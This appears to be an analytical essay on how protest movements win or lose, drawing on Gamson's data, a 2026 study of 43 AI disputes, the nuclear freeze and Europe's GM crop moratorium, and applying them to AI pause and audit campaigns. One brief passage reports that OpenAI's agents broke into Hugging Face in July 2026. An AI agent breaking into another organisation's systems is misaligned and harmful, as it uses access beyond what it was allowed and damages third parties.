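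Gamson counted two kinds of success. A group won acceptance if its opponent came to treat it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for. It won new advantages if those people gained something they had wanted. Together these give four possible outcomes:

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Full response | Co-optation |
| Not accepted | Preemption | Collapse |

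An AI company could co-opt a protest group by giving its leaders seats on an advisory board and changing nothing else. Or it could publish the safety reports the group wanted but refuse to meet its leaders, which Gamson would have called preemption (unrelated to federal law overriding state law). About 58% of the groups he studied won acceptance, new advantages or both, according to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, an undated chapter for students that shares its title with Giugni's review.

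It can be hard to decide what counts as a win. In 1934 the Townsend Movement began demanding a pension of $200 a month for Americans aged 60 or over, paid for by a sales tax. Congress never granted it, but the student chapter credits the movement with influencing the Social Security Act of 1935, which gave older people financial help. Campaigners who demanded a pause and got an audit law would have a similarly unclear result.

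### Single issues and demands to displace an opponent

Gamson found that groups with a single issue succeeded more often than groups with several. Groups did worse if they wanted to displace their opponent, for example by removing a boss rather than changing the boss's policy.

These two findings are hard to separate. A revolutionary party that wants to overthrow the government usually has a long list of other demands, so its failure could be due to either. Gamson mostly compared success rates for one factor at a time, which critics thought was the main weakness of his method. His sample was also small. If 30 of the groups had one issue, 23 had several, and every group had a 58% chance of success, the two success rates would still differ by 14 percentage points or more about three times in ten.

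Steedly and Foley (1979) reanalysed Gamson's published data in *The success of protest groups*. They looked at several factors together and found that groups that threatened to replace or destroy established ones usually failed. According to Giugni, this was the most important factor, followed by the number of allies, the absence of internal splits, and specific and limited goals. Narrow goals therefore helped, but less than not threatening to replace or destroy the opponent.

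The sociologist Jack Goldstone made a more serious challenge in 1980, arguing that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on whether it won, and that groups succeeded when a national crisis gave them an opportunity. But Frey and colleagues repeated the analysis in 1992 on three versions of the data, including one with Goldstone's corrections, and found that demands to displace an opponent still reduced a group's chances of winning. That finding has held up better than the one about single issues.

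Stop AI's demand that the US government shut down OpenAI is clearly a demand to displace an opponent. A conditional pause would not displace any company, since they would all survive and keep selling their existing models. PauseAI's demand is in between, because OpenAI could survive a pause of several years but would lose much of what its investors are paying for. None of Gamson's groups faced an opponent in quite this position, so his data can't show how much that loss would reduce PauseAI's chances.

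Allies may not help a group that makes such a demand. The student chapter reports that support from outsiders helped Gamson's groups in general, but not those that wanted to start a revolution or displace their opponent. And if Goldstone was right about crises, a group should have its demand ready before one arrives, because a legislator who wants to act within a week of an AI incident can use a finished bill more easily than a slogan.

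Fishman and Everson (2016), in *Mechanisms of Social Movement Success*, argue that protesters succeed less often by removing the people in power than by disruption or by what they call "conversation", in which talk itself helps to change a decision. They discuss Portugal, where the government dropped a plan to raise workers' social security contributions within days of nationwide protests against new austerity measures in September 2012. The protesters had objected to a particular measure, and ministers could raise the money another way, which they did by increasing income tax. Fishman and Everson think that demonstrators have much less influence on governments in Spain, so the same demand might have failed there.

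Academics who study protest also think clear demands matter. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), they rated infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement's success. These ratings are expert opinion rather than a count of wins and losses, but the one for infighting matches Gamson's data, in which groups that split did worse.

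### What happened in 43 disputes over AI

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studies more recent demands. It began with 87 possible cases from news reports, earlier research and the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and kept 43 in which people had taken concrete action to make a specific demand of someone responsible for an AI system. It sorts the outcomes into four levels, and one case can reach more than one level.

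| Outcome | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Someone who was harmed gets relief | Air Canada compensated a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares |
| System | An organisation changes or withdraws an AI system | The British government withdrew an algorithm that set school exam grades |
| Structural | Rules or practices change beyond one system | Congress passed the Take It Down Act after victims of sexual deepfakes campaigned for it |
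| Minimal or unresolved | Little or nothing | The 2023 pause letter |

The British students won quickly. In August 2020, after the government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, an algorithm gave many of them lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the system "robust" and "dependable", but the government abandoned it four days after publishing the results. The harm was immediate, everyone knew who was responsible, and officials already had the teachers' predictions to use instead.

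Pi and colleagues found the same conditions in three other disputes that ended within a year. One was over an algorithm that Stanford used to distribute Covid vaccines, and the other two were over harmful chatbots.

The pause letter met none of these conditions. It warned mostly of future harm, and its demand threatened the commercial plans of a whole industry. The letter was addressed to every AI laboratory, so no single laboratory could grant the demand in full. Pi and colleagues list the breadth of the demand among the reasons for its poor result.

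Some of this has changed since 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That harm has already happened, and the public knows which company was responsible, so it is easier to demand that companies report every such break-in. A pause lasting years would still threaten the companies' main business, and campaigners would still have to justify it mostly by pointing to disasters that haven't happened.

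Pi and colleagues suggest that when a demand threatens an organisation's core interests and the harm is still in the future, campaigners may get further by first collecting evidence and winning procedural rights. For example, many people can send coordinated freedom of information requests. AI protesters who took this advice would demand audits and incident reports before demanding a pause. They would also need to make sure the public could read them, because Illinois has exempted its incident reports from freedom of information requests.

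Sometimes a group wins and still doesn't get what it demanded. In Idaho, people with disabilities sued after the state used a formula to cut their care budgets. When the state claimed the formula was a trade secret, they argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge the cuts. They won a settlement in 2017 that required the state to replace the formula, but it hadn't fully introduced the replacement by 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began. An audit law could also take years to have any effect, so a campaign for one would have to continue after the governor signed it.

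A demand also needs someone who can enforce it. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had used without permission, because an American court could have made it pay. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has avoided paying most of its European fines by arguing that it is outside the regulators' jurisdiction.

A protest group can't use these cases to estimate its chance of winning. Pi and colleagues chose them for variety and stopped adding more when they were no longer learning anything new. They also relied on public sources, which miss complaints that an organisation settled quietly. If a third of the 43 had ended in a new law, that wouldn't mean a third of such demands succeed. The pause letter is a single case, so it is weak evidence of what years of marches might achieve.

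### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg proposed the nuclear freeze in 1980 as an alternative to campaigns against single weapons. She thought the technical arguments in those campaigns put people off. The campaigns also asked the United States to give something up while the Soviet Union kept building, so opponents could call them one-sided. And a government can replace one weapon with another, as President Jimmy Carter did in 1977 when he cancelled the B-1 bomber and chose to rely on cruise missiles instead.

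A halt by both countries avoided all of these problems. It was easy to explain, required as much of the Soviet Union as of the United States, and covered every type of nuclear weapon. The conditional pause takes the same approach to rival AI companies.

Ronald Reagan's administration unintentionally helped Forsberg's cause when, according to The Nation, one of its defence officials said that everyone would survive a nuclear war "if there are enough shovels to go around". After the first local votes in Massachusetts, campaigners put the freeze on ballots covering about a third of the American electorate, and it passed almost everywhere. In 1982 voters approved it in nine states, though only narrowly in California, and rejected it only in Arizona. On 12 June that year, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York, the largest protest in American history at the time.

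Congress was harder to win over:

- In August 1982, the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a weaker version that Reagan supported.
- On 4 May 1983, after Democrats had gained seats, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. An amendment would have ended the freeze if the two countries didn't soon agree to reduce their weapons.
- On 24 May, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile.
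- On 31 October, the Senate set a freeze proposal aside by 58 votes to 40.

Of the House's 435 members, 278 voted for the freeze and 239 for the MX missile, so at least 82 voted for both. They could because the resolution only asked Reagan to negotiate a freeze, and Congress could keep paying for new weapons until he succeeded. A chief executive who supports a pause "in principle" could likewise keep training models. It would have been much harder for members to support a demand that Congress refuse money for the MX and still vote to fund it, though Forsberg wanted to avoid such single-weapon campaigns.

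The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a nuclear freeze, but Reagan did change his approach. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a missile treaty.

Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the protesters. Lawrence Wittner gives the American and European peace movements much of the credit. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, later said that the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to its weapons plans in Congress and to Reagan's re-election. The student chapter also credits the movement with putting arms control on Reagan's agenda.

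The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Reagan changed course mainly because events in late 1983 made him fear an accidental nuclear war. Other historians point out that he had hated nuclear weapons long before the freeze campaign began, or give more credit to Gorbachev. The timing doesn't settle the question, because American and Soviet negotiators began talks on missiles in Europe in November 1981, seven months before the New York march but just after huge protests in European cities.

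The movement most likely made arms control more attractive to a president who already had other reasons to want it. In 2023 Charlie Harrison, who has studied protests against several technologies, roughly guessed that protests had raised the chance of Reagan's change of approach by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the treaties that followed by 5 to 15. He had spent only a few hours on this case, so his figures can't replace the historians' work.

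The public's interest faded, and by the 1984 election voters were more concerned about the economy than about nuclear weapons, according to the student chapter. But the campaign had created an organisation that later became part of Peace Action, which continued to campaign against nuclear weapons for decades.

### How Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops

Harrison studied the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in much more depth, spending 70 to 80 hours on it and surveying six historians. Scientists make these crops by changing a plant's genes directly, for example so that it survives a weedkiller. Campaigners had warned about the crops since the 1980s, but most of the public hadn't heard of them.

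Opinion changed quickly after 1996. That March, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". The first large shipments of GM crops arrived from America the same year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced they had cloned a sheep called Dolly. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, and Dolly didn't show that GM food was dangerous. But both made people less willing to trust scientists and officials who said food was safe, and newspapers became more hostile to GM crops.

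Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Harrison found no GM protests in this period with tens of thousands of people. Small groups got attention in other ways, such as dressing as superheroes and occupying a Monsanto office. Some activists also destroyed trial crops, which made field trials more expensive.

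The campaigners had allies in power after Green parties joined the governments of France in 1997 and Germany in 1998. National governments could also act on their own, and in 1997 several banned GM crops that the European Union had already approved. Supermarkets then began removing GM ingredients from their own products.

In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals of GM products. EU ministers needed 62 of their 87 votes to approve a product, so countries with 26 votes could block it, and these five had 30. The European Commission could legally have approved products itself when ministers were deadlocked, as it had done with a GM maize in 1997, but it chose not to for several years.

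This became known as a moratorium, although no law had created one. It resembled a training pause because it stopped new approvals but left most earlier ones in force. Its effect lasted, and in 2018 farmers grew GM crops on about 100,000 hectares in Europe, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Harrison guessed that protests had raised the chance of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points.

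The GM campaigners won partly because they needed only enough governments to withhold approval. The freeze campaigners needed a majority in both chambers of Congress, a willing president and the agreement of the Soviet Union. Residents who oppose a data centre are more like the GM campaigners, because one council's refusal can be enough to block it. People who want a treaty to pause AI face a task closer to that of the freeze campaigners.

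### Where the comparison with AI fails

Harrison had taken part in AI protests and hoped to learn whether protests could bring about an American pause on AI. He still concluded that a pause would be hard to win soon, mainly because so few politicians supported one. That obstacle is smaller now that Sanders and Casar have a bill. But Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, whereas Green ministers could help block approvals from inside their governments.

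A more basic difference is that a European ban on GM crops achieved much of what European campaigners wanted even though American farmers kept planting them. A French shopper who didn't want to eat GM food could avoid it. If France stopped training AI models and the United States didn't, someone in France who feared extinction would be in almost as much danger as before. The GM case is a better guide to demands that work locally, such as a ban on an AI system in schools.

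GM crops also mattered much less to relations between the great powers than AI does.

In Europe, differences between national laws helped the campaigners. Food and seed companies came to support common European rules because the existing ones varied by country, and the strictest governments could block any common rules they considered too weak. American AI companies also complain that laws vary by state, but Congress can override the strictest states, so the same complaint could lead to weaker rules.

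AI companies have far more money to spend on politics than seed companies had. Worldwide sales of GM seed were about $2.3 billion in 1999, while OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of more than $40 billion in August 2026. In 2023 Harrison thought AI companies were probably spending no more on lobbying than the biotechnology industry had in the late 1990s, but warned that this could soon change.

Shoppers gained little from GM food beyond slightly lower prices, while many people use AI every day. Harrison didn't consider this difference a serious problem for a training pause, because people could keep the tools they already had. But companies can promise that the next model will cure diseases, and a pause would delay any such benefits.

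The trigger events of the 1990s also seem to have changed more minds than the AI incidents of 2026. Opposition to GM crops rose by 18 points or more in each of the three countries above, while American concern about the speed of AI barely changed after the Hugging Face attack. Since most Americans were already worried, AI campaigners may gain more by turning that concern into votes than by raising it further.

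### A worked comparison

A group can compare two demands by estimating how good it would be to win each one and how likely the group is to win it, then multiplying the two estimates for each demand.

Suppose a group values a pause at 100 points and an audit law at 5, and thinks it has a 1% chance of winning the pause and a 30% chance of winning the audit law. Multiplying value by probability gives the pause a score of 100 × 0.01 = 1 and the audit law a score of 5 × 0.30 = 1.5, so the group should campaign for the audit law.

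If the chance of winning a pause were 2%, the pause would score 2, which is higher than the other demand. At 1.5%, the two would score the same. An organiser who thinks a pause is unrealistic and one who thinks it is the only serious demand might therefore differ by just one percentage point in their estimates of the chance of winning it.

Winning one demand can also change the chance of winning another. An audit law might make a pause more likely, because inspectors would gain experience and companies would have to keep better records. But it might make a pause less likely if lawmakers decided they had dealt with the problem. The AI Policy Institute's poll gives some reason to worry about this, since support for a ban fell when voters could choose mandatory standards instead.

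Suppose winning the audit law raises the chance of a later pause by one percentage point. The group has a 30% chance of winning the law, so this adds 0.30 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.3 to the law's score. If winning the law lowers the chance of a pause by one point, the score falls by 0.3.

| Assumption | Pause campaign | Audit campaign |
|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 1 | 1.5 |
| The chance of winning a pause is 2% | 2 | 1.5 |
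| Winning audits makes a later pause one point more likely | 1 | 1.8 |
| Winning audits makes a later pause one point less likely | 1 | 1.2 |

Audits stay ahead in the last two rows. They would fall behind only if winning them lowered the chance of a later pause by more than about 1.7 points. Someone who opposes audits because they might replace a pause would need to believe the effect is at least this large, or disagree with one of the other estimates.

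A group should count only how much its own campaign raises the chance of winning. Counting the full chance is a common mistake. If an audit law valued at 5 has a 30% chance with the campaign and a 25% chance without it, the campaign adds five percentage points, which are worth 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. If a campaign for a pause valued at 100 raises its chance from 0.5% to 1%, it adds 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. The pause campaign is then the better choice, even though the audit law is far more likely to pass.

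A lost campaign can still be worth something, as the Townsend Movement shows, but the example has so far counted it as zero. Suppose a failed pause campaign has a 20% chance of leading lawmakers to pass the audit law instead. On the first estimates, this adds 0.99 × 0.20 × 5, or about 1 point, and doubles the pause campaign's score to about 2.

A losing campaign can also gain recruits. If thousands of people join to demand a pause and stay after losing, they might raise the chance of winning one later by half a percentage point. This would add 0.99 × 0.005 × 100, or about 0.5, enough to make the pause roughly equal to audits on the first estimates. If defeat drives people away instead, the group should subtract from its estimate. A group that has lost a campaign before could check how many of its members were still active a year later.

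The example assumes that both campaigns need the same money and effort. If the audit campaign needed twice as much, perhaps because the group had to hire lawyers, its score for the same money and effort would fall from 1.5 to 0.75.

Members of a coalition may also disagree about the values. A nurse who mainly wants hospitals to stop using unreliable software might give a pause on new models only 2 points. With a 1% chance of being won, the pause would score 0.02 for her. Averaging her numbers with those of someone who fears extinction would produce a score that neither believed. They could instead look for a demand that scores reasonably well for both.

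The chance of winning a pause is the least certain estimate. Gamson's 58% includes groups that won only acceptance, and Pi and colleagues' cases don't give a success rate. A sensible person could put the chance at 0.2% or at 3%, giving the pause a score from 0.2 to 3. A group can't remove this uncertainty by calculating more carefully, but it can test some of its assumptions on a smaller scale. Before a campaign, it could write down how many lawmakers it expects to support each demand and how many new members it expects to keep for six months. If it recruits far fewer people for the pause than it predicted, it should lower the pause's score before choosing its next demand.
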